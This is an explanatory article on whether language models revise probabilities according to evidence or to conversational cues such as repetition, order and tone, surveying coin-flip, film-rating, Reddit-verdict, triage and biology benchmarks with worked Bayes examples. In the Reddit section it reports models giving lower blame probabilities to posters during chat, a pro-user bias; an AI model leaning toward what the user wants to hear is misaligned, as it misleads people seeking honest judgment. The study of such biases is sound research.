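# Do Language Models Update on Evidence or on Conversational Momentum?

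## What it means for a belief to follow the evidence

A large language model is a computer program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Over many messages, users add facts, objections and documents, and the assistant's answer to a question often changes. Researchers who study belief updating ask whether these changes are the right ones. An answer may change because new information warrants it, or because of something that carries no information about the question, such as how often a claim came up.

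Suppose a user writes that a washing machine has stopped with water in the drum, and asks whether the drain pump has failed. The model replies that a blocked hose is more likely and puts the chance of a failed pump at 30 percent. The user then writes that the machine hums when it should drain, and adds, "I still think it's the pump." The model now puts the chance at 63 percent.

The humming is a fact about the machine, and it may account for the whole change. But the same message also disagrees with the model, mentions the pump a second time, and comes right before the new answer. These features could have changed the number without the humming, although even bare disagreement can carry a little information, since a user standing next to the machine may know something. One number from before the message and one from after it are not enough to tell which feature caused the change.

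### One growing text

Each message in a conversation is a turn, whether it comes from the user, the model or a tool such as a search engine. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, explains that the software joins all the turns into one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Special tokens mark the source of each message. The model then continues this sequence, which includes its own earlier replies.

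The model also normally retains nothing between turns. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request as independent, with earlier messages supplied again. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers usually send the full history every time, although a feature in beta testing can store it for a few minutes. The model's context is the text available to it when it produces its next answer. In the washing machine case, the context for the second answer includes the model's own "30 percent" as text, like everything else.

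Conversations are unusually easy to experiment on because earlier replies need not have come from the model, as Anthropic tells developers. A researcher can insert an answer the model never gave, or delete one it did give, without changing any other words.

### Reading a belief

In these experiments, a model's belief in a claim is the probability it gives to that claim. This definition implies nothing about inner experience. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number can describe a model's behaviour. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred one hidden number per case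 from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, so "belief" is a looser description of their behaviour.

Researchers read beliefs in two ways, and both have real defects.

The first uses the probabilities a model computes for every possible next token. An experimenter can pose a question with options A and B and read off the probability of each letter. This gives a finely graded measure, but it can mislead because the probability belongs to a string of text and only indirectly to a claim. In an example from *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), a model wrote the word "At" with a probability of only 0.252, but "After" (0.222) and "Now" (0.173) would have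 worked as well, so the low figure reflected a choice of wording. Fixed options reduce this problem but introduce a bias toward certain positions in the list. In *BayesBench*, a set of tests of belief updating, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) handle this bias by asking each question several times with the options rotated.

A more serious difficulty is that token probabilities depend on surrounding text that has no bearing on the claim. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each model's answers fixed and changed only the words before them, for five open models and four sets of questions. The answers had a mean probability of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a best guess and a confidence. The ranking of the answers by probability also changed, so no simple rescaling would correct for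 this. A before-and-after comparison is therefore only worth making if the question used to measure the belief has the same wording and format both times.

The other way is to ask the model to state a probability. This works with any model and lets it reason first, but the answers are coarse. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, collected 13,056 stated probabilities from each of several models, including frontier models, and found fewer than 100 distinct values per model. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) describes a partial remedy that combines the two methods by averaging over the digits the model could have written, each weighted by its token probability.

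*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small chat models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Confidence that starts this high can barely rise in response to supporting evidence. Steyvers and Peters also judged stated confidence less reliable than confidence derived from token probabilities, according to the summary of their review in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026).

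These warnings apply less to the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder found that in the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance they got from all the other answers together. That probability still varied from run to run. When they sampled several stretches of reasoning about the same case, for two models of different ability, about half of the variation in the stated probability came from which stretch the model happened to write. So a belief can differ between two readings without new evidence, and it takes repeated runs to tell a real shift from this variation.

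Researchers can also check whether a model acts on the probability it states. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin et al., 2026) tests whether the model's decision helps predict the true outcome once the stated probability is known. If it does, the decision drew on information that the stated probability left out.

### Odds and the weight of evidence

Bayes' rule fixes how far a belief should move. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

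posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the belief before a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the belief after it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose 60 percent of washing machines with a failed pump hum without draining, as do 15 percent of those that have stopped for other reasons. The likelihood ratio is then 60/15, or 4. A prior of 0.30 means odds of 3 to 7, and multiplying by 4 gives odds of 12 to 7, or a probability of 0.63. On these made-up figures, the model in the example changed its belief by the right amount.

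Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the weight of evidence, which is negative when the evidence counts against a claim. His paper *Weight of Evidence* gives the rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". Alan Turing was already scoring evidence this way in 1941 to break wartime ciphers, with Good as his main statistical assistant. Turing's unit was the ban, named after Banbury, the town where the scoring sheets were printed. Good recalled in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) that a tenth of a ban, the deciban, is about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that human intuition can notice. One deciban moves a belief from 0.50 to roughly 0.56. A likelihood ratio of 4 is worth about 6 decibans, and a ratio of 10 is worth 10.

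Suppose the user then adds that the machine belongs to a batch whose pumps the maker has recalled. If this evidence also has a likelihood ratio of 4 and is independent of the humming, both among machines with failed pumps and among the rest, the belief rises to 0.87. Good notes that weights add up in this simple way only under that independence condition. If the user instead pastes in the sentence about the humming again, the copy is equally probable whether or not the pump has failed. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, its weight is zero, and the belief should stay at 0.63.

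| What the context contains | Odds | Log-odds in decibans | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first question only | 3 to 7 | −3.7 | 0.30 |
| The humming | 12 to 7 | +2.3 | 0.63 |
| The humming and the recall | 48 to 7 | +8.4 | 0.87 |
| The humming, stated twice | 12 to 7 | +2.3 | 0.63 |

Order drops out of the sum as well. The humming and the recall lead to 0.87 whichever comes first.

Log-odds also show why differences in plain probability are a poor measure of changes in belief. Going from 0.50 to 0.54 takes less than one deciban, while going from 0.95 to 0.99, also four points, takes about seven. The coarseness of stated probabilities therefore matters most near 0 and 1, where rounding by a few points can hide or invent a change as large as the one the humming justified. A stated 100 percent corresponds to infinite log-odds, so experimenters have to cap it before using it in calculations.

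This all requires knowing the likelihood ratio, and for a washing machine nobody knows it exactly. When experimenters build the process that generates the evidence, such as a simulated coin, they can compute the correct posterior and use it as an exact reference. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, took the ratio from the model itself. In one of their texts, a speaker states a preference for "social observers" and then names a favourite author, Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The researchers measured the probability the model gave the preference given each author, and compared the ratio of these probabilities with how far the preference shifted the model's odds between the authors. The two correlated in every model, more strongly in larger ones. But in the models they tabulated, each unit of expected change came with only about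 0.3 to 0.5 units of actual change, where consistent updating would give 1.

That result shows a gap between a model's own probabilities, and it would hold even if the model were badly wrong about novelists. It is less clear how much the result shows about belief. Imran and colleagues tested only models without chat training, with up to about 14 billion parameters, and they suspect that the shortfall is related to how improbable their evidence sentences were as text. Noise in the measured ratios would also flatten the relation.

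### Overreaction, underreaction and momentum

A model overreacts when its belief changes more than the weight of evidence justifies, and underreacts when it changes less. If the humming had moved the model from 0.30 to 0.80, its log-odds would have risen by 9.7 decibans on evidence worth 6.0, an overreaction. A slope below 1 can mean either error in published work, because researchers put different quantities on the axes. Imran and colleagues measure belief change per unit of evidence, so a slope below 1 means underreaction. Igoe and colleagues measure the change in the odds that a hypothesis proves true per unit of belief change, and there the same slope means overreaction.

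Both terms describe the size of a change without specifying its cause. A cue is a feature of the conversation other than its evidence: position, repetition, length, tone, or who is speaking. Conversational momentum is a change in belief, or resistance to change, caused by cues. A model shows momentum if it moves to 0.87 when the user mentions the humming again, or if it stays at 0.30 because its earlier "30 percent" is still in the context.

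A model can overreact without momentum, by reading too much into the humming itself when no cue is involved. Errors can also cancel. Suppose the humming adds only 3 decibans, half of what it should, and the user's insistence adds another 3. The model's belief is then 0.63, exactly the value Bayes' rule gives, so checking only the final number would reveal neither error. Separating the effects of evidence and cues requires comparing conversations that differ in only one of them.

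### Where the experiments come from

Most of these designs began as experiments on people. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues used two bags of poker chips with different mixtures of colours. The experimenter drew chips from one bag, and after each draw the subject estimated the probability that the chips were coming from a given bag. Since the mixtures were known, Bayes' rule gave the correct probability after each draw. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people usually changed their estimates less than the rule prescribes. They came closest to it when they gave their estimates as odds on a logarithmic scale.

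Other psychologists each studied a single cue. In the 1940s, Solomon Asch read out the same list of a person's traits in opposite orders, and listeners formed different impressions of the person. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1970s that an arbitrary number pulls later estimates towards itself, an effect they called anchoring. In the same decade, Lynn Hasher and colleagues found that people rated plausible statements as truer after encountering them several times.

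By then the record looked contradictory. Edwards's subjects were too cautious, but many other studies, recounted in Griffin and Tversky (2002), *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, found people from physicians to security analysts too sure of themselves. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, reporting on his work with Dale Griffin, traced both errors to people's habit of attending to the strength of evidence (how extreme it looks) at the expense of its weight (how much of it there is or how credible it is). Good's "weight" is different, since it already takes account of both. If one bag has 70 percent red chips and another has 30 percent, three reds in three draws favour the first bag by a factor of 12.7. Ten reds in seventeen draws favour it by the same factor, because only the surplus of reds over the other colour counts. On Tversky's account, people will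 be too confident after the three draws and too hesitant after the seventeen. Overreaction on one task and underreaction on another can thus have the same source, which may also be true when different experiments on language models seem to disagree.

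## Coin flips revealed one per turn

The simplest task in BayesBench, a set of tests by Samanta and colleagues, resembles Edwards's poker-chip experiments. The researchers tell a model that it is predicting flips of a coin with an unknown bias. They then reveal 100 flips, one per message, and ask for predictions of the next flip as the record grows. The true chance of heads is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Between flips, the researchers insert the word "Noted." as the model's reply.

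Edwards's subjects knew what the two bags contained. Here the bias could be anything from 0 to 1, and the exact reference treats every value as equally likely at the start, an assumption called a uniform prior. The correct probability that the next flip lands heads is then

(1 + heads) / (2 + flips)

This is the proportion of heads after adding one head and one tail to the observed flips. Seven heads in ten flips give 8/12, or 0.67, which is a little below the observed 0.70 because ten flips can easily produce extra heads by chance. Seventy heads in a hundred flips give 71/102, which is almost exactly 0.70.

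Expressed as odds, the rule is (1 + heads):(1 + tails). The first head moves the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, a likelihood ratio of 2, or 3 decibans. After seven heads in ten flips, another head moves them from 8:4 to 9:4, only half a deciban. The same message should therefore move the belief about six times as far on the first flip as on the eleventh.

### Reading a prediction from one letter

Samanta and colleagues allow the model to answer only A or B and read the probability it assigns to each letter. To correct for position bias, they ask every question twice, once with A meaning heads and once with A meaning tails, and average the two probabilities for heads. If a model's belief in heads is 0.67 and it adds 0.10 to whichever option is labelled A, the two readings are 0.77 and 0.57, which average to 0.67.

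The bias cancels exactly only if it adds the same amount each time. If it multiplies the odds, the average is too moderate. For example, a belief of 0.90 combined with a fourfold preference for A would produce readings of 0.97 and 0.69, which average 0.83.

The wording of the question is a bigger worry. Anyone who thinks the chance of heads is 0.67 should predict heads on every flip. A model that does this will put nearly all its probability on the letter for heads, and the experimenter will record a belief close to 1 instead of 0.67. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, treat such one-letter answers as decisions and measure them separately from the model's estimate of how many of the next hundred tosses will land heads.

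Samanta and colleagues tested seven open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller models moved too little and the larger ones gave probabilities more extreme than the flips justified. Samanta and colleagues call the second error overreaction. They may be right, and Igoe and colleagues also found overreaction to biological findings. But the larger models would produce the same results if they were just better at working out which side the coin favoured and then answered with that side.

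Losing count is a less likely explanation, because every request for a prediction restates the running totals of heads and tails.

### The same flips in one message or many

Samanta and colleagues also gave the models the whole record in a single message. Since the flips and the totals are identical, a consistent model should make the same prediction either way. The smaller models often made different predictions, and the difference shrank as models got larger. It was largest for the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, so they varied how many flips each message to that model contained.

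| Flips per message | Mean error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4 |
| 2 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 15.3 |
| 25 | 17.7 |
| 50 | 21.5 |
| 100 | 18.2 |

Models did better when the flips came in batches of five or ten than when one message contained them all, so the number of messages cannot fully explain the problem. Samanta and colleagues conclude that it comes from spreading very short items over many turns. They did not see it in tasks where each message carries a complete fact.

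These errors are large in absolute terms. A program that ignored the flips and always answered 0.5 would miss the correct value by roughly 17 points on average across the three coins. At its best, the model did only slightly better than that. With one flip per message it did much worse, so updating too little cannot fully explain its errors.

In an earlier study, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. They wrote the flips out as one running sentence and measured the probability each model gave to "heads" as the next word. All the models leaned towards heads before seeing any flips. They then updated roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, except that they gave older flips less weight.

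Gupta and colleagues measured this discount by fitting a factor by which each new flip multiplies the influence of all the earlier ones. The factor was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so all the flips it had seen counted for about as much as eight flips at full weight. For the version trained to follow instructions, as chat models are, the factor was 0.47, equivalent to about two flips.

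Gupta and colleagues fitted the discount factor on a sequence of flips in which the coin's bias switched from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. An observer who suspected such a switch would be right to give recent flips more weight, so the size of the discount does not by itself show an error. With a fixed coin, discounting earlier flips would be a clear case of conversational momentum, since a flip's position carries no information about the bias.

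### How much an old belief is worth

A single prediction also doesn't show how much another flip would change it. One head in two flips and twenty heads in forty both give a 0.5 probability of heads, but another head should raise the first estimate to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

Li and colleagues measured this firmness in nine open chat models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They presented the same flips either as a written-out sequence or as totals, then added new flips and used the change in the model's prediction to calculate how many flips' weight it gave its earlier belief. A belief based on 64 flips should have the weight of 64 flips. Across the models, the measured weight ranged from 20 to 53 flips after they read the sequence, and from 9 to 151 after they read the totals. The largest model came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

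The sequence and the totals carry the same information about the coin, but the form itself affects how much the next piece of evidence shifts the models' predictions, even where the current predictions agree. This discrepancy nearly vanished when the models first wrote down the counts as part of their reasoning. The 64 flips then carried the weight of 58 to 67 flips in either form. However, the models followed the written count even when it was wrong.

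Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar divide in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. Models that answered without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, computed exact posteriors when the researchers supplied the probabilities, and they stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could run code, they also came close on problems that have no exact formula. BayesBench's coin results come from fairly small models that had to answer immediately with a letter, so they are a poor guide to what the best current models can do when they can reason before answering.

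### From coins to sentences

A coin task tests whether a model can combine pieces of evidence whose meaning is fixed. It also exposes the effects of order and format, because any difference between a model's answers to two versions of the same flips must be an error. But every flip is equally reliable, and nobody has a stake in how it lands. In the washing machine example, the hard part was judging how much more often a machine hums when its pump has failed. A model could handle every coin task perfectly and still treat the humming as much stronger evidence than it is.

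Imran and colleagues used evidence closer to the ordinary kind. They compared each model's changes in belief with the changes its own probabilities implied, both measured in log-odds. They call the correlation between the two the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. It is 1 if the two always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

They computed the measure over 6,460 comparisons. It was 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 140 million parameters and 0.74 for a Qwen model with about 15 billion, and it correlated strongly with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.91). Even the Qwen model updated in the direction its own probabilities implied only 76 percent of the time.

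A model can have a high coefficient and still make large errors, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of the changes. A model that always moved a third as far as it should would score a perfect 1. The result also may not apply to conversation, because none of these models had chat training, which changes the probabilities used to calculate the coefficient. In Gupta and colleagues' results, instruction training nearly halved the discount factor for Llama but raised it from 0.69 to 0.91 for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, so the direction of the change is hard to predict.

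Imran and colleagues also used short texts that present one piece of evidence, whereas a conversation continues over many turns. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the same coefficient to games played over several rounds. The coefficient fell as the games continued, both for the beliefs the models stated and for those inferred from their internal activity. In the simpler games, the coefficient for the inferred beliefs had dropped below half its starting value by round 10.

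### Guessing a stranger's taste in films

BayesBench's second task uses richer evidence but still has an exact reference to compare the model's answers against. Samanta and colleagues sorted users of the film-rating site MovieLens into four taste profiles, such as people who love dark thrillers and people who love family films. The prompt gives each profile's share of users and its average rating for each of 50 films. In one version, labels such as "Item 14" replace the titles so that the model cannot use prior knowledge of the films. A new user's ratings then arrive one per turn, and the model must identify which profile the user fits and predict the user's rating of one more film.

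The researchers scored each answer by its distance from the correct probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 means no overlap. Larger models were better at recognising the user, and the distance for the profile fell from 61 in the smallest models to 45 in the largest. But they were worse at giving probabilities for what the user would do. The distance for the rating rose from 28 in the smallest Llama model to 53 in the largest, and it reached 66 in the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

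Samanta and colleagues see a gap between what models infer and what they use. Some of their evidence supports this. Several models predicted ratings better, though only modestly, when told which profile they themselves had found most likely.

However, the scoring may account for part of the gap. The model must again answer with a single letter. If the correct probability of the most likely rating is 40 percent and a model assigns all its probability to that rating, its distance is 60, even though its guess is the best available. To prevent a simple lookup, the prompt also omits how each profile rates the further film, but the reference prediction requires that information. And the model's replies are its own earlier guesses about the profile, so their influence is mixed with that of the ratings.

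### When the user tells the story

The last two tasks use ordinary language and have no exact reference, so Samanta and colleagues instead compare different ways of delivering the same facts.

The social-judgment task uses 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top-voted verdict is treated as correct. A separate model splits each post into a series of facts, typically eight. In the passive version, the facts arrive one per message and each gets the reply "Noted." In the active version, a second copy of the tested model plays the poster and works one fact into each chatty message, and the tested model replies. The poster is neutral, guilty or defensive. After each fact, the researchers ask the tested model for a verdict, read the probabilities and delete the question so it cannot influence what follows.

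In active conversation, the models gave a lower probability that the poster was in the wrong. This pro-user bias was strongest early on, when the facts were mostly background. Larger models corrected much of it as more damaging facts came out, while smaller ones tended to keep it. By the end, active conversation had increased the error on posters who were in the wrong and reduced it on those who were not. With both groups weighted equally, the average error rose substantially in only two of the seven models, so an overall accuracy score could easily have hidden the bias.

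The poster's style did not clearly affect the accuracy of the final verdicts, but it did change the replies. When posters sounded guilty, models argued against the self-blame in 6 to 20 percent of their turns, compared with at most 5 percent for the other styles. In one case, an employee takes damaged beer home against his boss's orders and admits to feeling bad about it. The final probability that he was in the wrong was 0.06 from the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 1.0 from the one with 70 billion.

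Samanta and colleagues assigned the styles, so style carries no information about the verdict within the experiment, but the models had no way to detect this. Outside the experiment, a person who feels guilty may well have done something wrong, so a model that treats remorse as weak evidence is not obviously wrong.

It is also hard to attribute the pro-user bias to any one cue, because the passive and active versions differ in several ways. The passive version instructs the model to judge, while the active version instructs it to hold a conversation and reflect back what it hears. The active messages are also worded differently, and the model's own replies stay in the context. Each model talked to a copy of itself, so a comparison between models is partly a comparison between the copies playing the user. Only 14 of the 100 posters were in the wrong, so the more important half of the result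 rests on few cases.

Style plays a different role in the medical task. A simulated patient reveals symptoms one at a time, and the model judges whether the case is an emergency, urgent, safe to watch for a day or two, or routine. Some patients report plainly, while others exaggerate, play everything down or insist on a diagnosis they found online. The underlying symptoms are the same in each style, but "excruciating" is weaker evidence of an emergency from someone who describes every ache that way, so the model should work out how the patient talks and discount the description accordingly.

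The strongest models inferred the patient's style well, giving the true style a probability of about 0.80 by the middle of the conversation. Yet the models' errors about urgency stayed roughly flat as the symptoms accumulated. Naming the inferred style in the question reduced the error for several of the medium and large models, which suggests that they had the information but were not using it.

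Even when the patient reported symptoms plainly, active conversation lowered the final probability of the correct urgency level by 0.05 to 0.17 in five of the seven models, compared with passive delivery of the same symptoms. The two largest models showed no clear difference. An anxious or dismissive tone cannot explain the drop, but the model's own replies might, since the passive version contains nothing from the model except "Noted."

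## Biology findings revealed one by one and in different orders

Researchers can check belief updates against outcomes even when the evidence has no exact reference, by using hypotheses whose truth they already know. EDB-Bio, a biology benchmark that Igoe and colleagues released in October 2026, does this with about 96,000 published experimental results. It hides each result and asks a model how likely the result is to support a stated hypothesis, given up to 16 findings from other experiments.

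The hypotheses come from three kinds of research. Some are claims that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a particular line of cancer cells. Others are claims that a cell line needs a certain gene to grow, which laboratories test by disabling the gene. The rest link a genetic variant to a human trait.

In one case, the hypothesis is that encorafenib, a melanoma drug, raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in a line of stomach cancer cells. The model receives six findings. The drug lowered the gene's activity in a line of lung cells and raised it by a similar amount in a line of skin cells. A different drug had no clear effect in the stomach cells, and the other three findings involve unrelated drugs and cells. The hidden experiment supported the hypothesis, but nobody could have calculated the right probability from these findings.

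Bioinformaticians ranked the kinds of evidence by relevance. For a hypothesis about a drug's effect on a gene, the most relevant finding is the same drug's effect on that gene in other cells. The rest, in decreasing relevance, are findings on drugs that work the same way, findings on other drugs in the same cells, a summary of the drug's effects on all genes, and unrelated experiments. The findings appear in random order, each with a label such as "same drug as target, different cell line".

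To measure updates, Igoe and colleagues posed 768 of the hypotheses 17 times each, starting with no findings and adding one each time, up to 16. Every question was a fresh prompt, so the model's earlier estimates could not influence its later ones as they might in a real conversation.

### Comparing updates with outcomes

The change in log-odds from one estimate to the next is how heavily the model weighted the new finding. One hypothesis is not enough to tell whether an update of 8 decibans was the right size, but thousands of updates are. If updates of 8 decibans are the right size, the hypotheses that received them should have 8 decibans higher odds of proving true than hypotheses that started from the same belief and barely moved.

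Igoe and colleagues sorted each model's updates into five groups by size. They then compared the odds of being true in each group with the odds in the group whose updates were closest to zero, matching updates with similar starting beliefs. Plotting these differences in actual odds against the average size of the updates gives a line through the origin, and its slope is β:

β = change in the actual log-odds / change in the model's log-odds

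A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size on average. A slope below 1 means overreaction, and a slope above 1 means underreaction.

The lowest slope, 0.13, came from Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters, when it answered without reasoning first. If this model raises a belief from 0.50 to 0.86, an update of 8 decibans, the outcomes justify an update of only about 1 deciban, to 0.56. The model's updates are therefore about eight times too large (1/0.13).

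Every model had a slope below 1. The best model, which Igoe and colleagues trained themselves, had a slope of 0.89, and Qwen3 had a slope of 0.13. Two frontier models from the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, fell between them.

They made three versions of this model, called Ibis0, by training Qwen3 on hypotheses with known outcomes. One version states a probability immediately and another reasons first. Both learned from the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. If a hypothesis has a chance q of being true and the model states p, the expected score is

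q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when p = q. With a true chance of 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 1 gives 0.30. This scoring rule is strictly proper, meaning that only stating the true chance gives the best expected score. The third version, the classifier, outputs a single number instead of text and learned from a different strictly proper rule.

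The version that answers immediately had the slope of 0.89, the only one whose margin of error included 1. The classifier's slope was 0.41.

The slopes probably exaggerate how much the models that write their answers overreact. These models give somewhat different probabilities each time they answer the same prompt, and Igoe and colleagues took only one answer per prompt. The random variation looks like updating but is unrelated to the outcomes, so it pulls the slope towards zero. If half the variance in a model's updates were random, its slope would be 0.5 even if its updates were otherwise the right size. The classifier always gives the same number for the same prompt, so its slope of 0.41 is stronger evidence of overreaction.

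The calculation also leaves out findings that did not change a model's stated probability. These were 68 percent of all findings for the model with the slope of 0.89. When that model updated, the change was about the right size, but it may have failed to update on findings that warranted a small change.

Overlapping evidence may explain part of the overreaction. A biologist learns less from a drug's effects in two similar cell lines than from two independent results. A model that treats the overlapping results as independent will update too much, even if it judges each one correctly on its own. The slope does not separate this error from a general tendency to read too much into results.

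### Good forecasts with badly sized updates

The classifier made the best forecasts of any model, with a Brier score of 0.177, despite its slope of 0.41. Some of its success did not depend on the findings. For hypotheses about genetic variants, it gave the true answer an average probability of 0.729 before it received any findings, and 16 findings added only 0.05. Igoe and colleagues attribute this high starting probability to variants that people tend to inherit together, which carry nearly the same signal.

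By contrast, when untrained Qwen3 answered immediately, 16 findings moved its beliefs towards the truth by 4.4 decibans on average. This was the largest average shift of any model, compared with 1.4 for Claude Opus 5. But Qwen3 also had the worst Brier score, 0.334, because large updates worsen the score when they go the wrong way or overshoot.

The frontier models' forecasts look surprisingly poor. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277 and GPT-5.6-sol 0.288 (lower is better), while a forecaster who always said 0.5 would have scored 0.25. But Claude Opus 5 was fairly good at telling true hypotheses from false ones. Given one of each at random, it would assign the true one the higher probability about 75 percent of the time. Its main problem was that its probabilities were too low overall.

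That mistake may be reasonable, since only about 9 percent of the measurements in the drug data show a significant effect. But Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that half were true, which makes expecting most of them to fail a bad prior for this benchmark. Instructing models to start from 0.5 improved their probabilities only modestly and made them worse at telling hypotheses apart. A simple rescaling, fitted to known outcomes, improved Claude Opus 5's score to 0.200 and barely changed how it ranked the hypotheses. The slope is mostly unaffected by a bad prior because it compares updates from similar starting beliefs.

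All the models usually updated in the right direction. Their average update was positive for supporting findings, negative for refuting ones and small for inconclusive ones. But the size of the updates only loosely followed the experts' ranking of relevance. For the Ibis0 version that answers immediately, the rank correlation between size and relevance was 0.18 to 0.37, depending on the field. For the classifier, it was 0.09 to 0.19.

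Even an ideal judge would not reach a correlation of 1, because a highly relevant experiment with an inconclusive result should barely change a belief, and 88 percent of the drug findings were inconclusive. Some disagreements involved particular kinds of evidence. All the models gave less weight than the experts to drugs that work the same way as the one in question, and Claude Opus 5 gave unusually high weight to summaries of a drug's effects on all genes. Igoe and colleagues leave open whether the models or the experts were wrong.

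### The same findings in a different order

If the meaning of each piece of evidence does not depend on its place in the sequence, the final belief should be the same in every order. This property is called order invariance. The rule holds even when pieces of evidence overlap. Write W(A) for the weight of finding A, and W(B given A) for what B adds once A is known. Then

W(A) + W(B given A) = W(B) + W(A given B)

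In either order, the two updates should add up to the weight of both findings together. Suppose two similar experiments each provide 6 decibans of evidence alone but only 8 together. Whichever comes first should move the belief by 6, and the other should then add 2. A larger first update is therefore not an error in itself. To test order invariance, an experimenter has to compare the final beliefs across orders.

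Igoe and colleagues placed one strong supporting finding first, fourth, seventh or last among ten findings. The other nine were uninformative and always appeared in the same order. The researchers then took the final belief when the strong finding came first and subtracted the average final belief from the other three cases. A positive difference indicates primacy (early evidence counts for more), and a negative one indicates recency (later evidence counts for more).

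A second test paired a real supporting finding with a copy that reversed its effect. The researchers measured the weight each model gave to the original alone, to the copy alone and to both together, averaging over the two possible orders. If a model gives the original +6 decibans and the copy −5, it should give the pair +1. If it gives the pair +4, it differs from the sum by 3 decibans.

| Model | Brier score | Effect of coming first (decibans) | Departure from the sum (decibans) |
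|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, immediate answer | 0.334 | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | 0.193 | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | +1.01 | 4.16 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | −0.27 | 1.55 |

The order effects are small, about one deciban at most on average. Claude Opus 5 gives more weight to later evidence, which shifts its answer by less than two percentage points when the probability is near 0.50. Effects in opposite directions can cancel in an average, so order could still have changed GPT-5.6-sol's answer in individual cases, even though its average effect is close to zero.

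A finding's position in the list carried no information in this test. Every finding had a label stating its relation to the hypothesis, so position could add little, even if it might be reasonable to assume that a list starts with its most relevant entry.

The test of opposing findings is harder to interpret. Weights add up exactly only when findings are independent. Here the model sees two results that are identical except for the direction of the effect, so a careful reader might suspect that the measurement is unreliable, which neither result would suggest alone. Small departures from the sum may therefore be reasonable. Qwen3's departure of 7.54 decibans is much harder to defend, since it is enough to move a belief from 0.50 to 0.85.

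Written reasoning lowered the effect of coming first by about half a deciban in both Qwen3 and Ibis0. The interval for Qwen3 only just excludes zero, so the evidence comes mainly from Ibis0. In Ibis0, reasoning turned a slight preference for early evidence into a slight preference for late evidence, so an order effect remained. In the second test, reasoning brought Qwen3 much closer to the sum but made no clear difference in Ibis0.

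Training on proper scoring rules helped the two versions of Ibis0 that write their answers. The classifier became more consistent than Qwen3 when given opposing findings, but it had the largest order effect of all. A likely reason is that a scoring rule is applied to each forecast separately, so a model can score well while giving different probabilities for two orders of the same evidence. GPT-5.6-sol did well on both tests without this training, so it isn't necessary for consistency.

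### Character traits and criminal trials

In Asch's experiment with lists of traits, the traits listed first shaped people's impressions most. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, ran a version of this experiment on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He made 200 pairs of imaginary job candidates. The two candidates in each pair had the same three good and three bad traits, but one list began with the good traits and the other with the bad ones.

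When the models were asked to choose between the two candidates, GPT-4o picked the one whose good traits came first in 65.5 percent of pairs and the other in 31 percent. Gemini chose each equally often. Claude always refused to choose, saying, for example, that the candidates had exactly the same characteristics.

The results changed when the models scored each candidate from 1 to 5 in a separate prompt. GPT-4o and Claude usually gave both candidates the same score. When the scores differed, all three models tended to favour the candidate whose good traits came last.

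| Model | Higher score with good traits first | Higher score with good traits last | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.5% | 23% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.5% | 59% | 39.5% |
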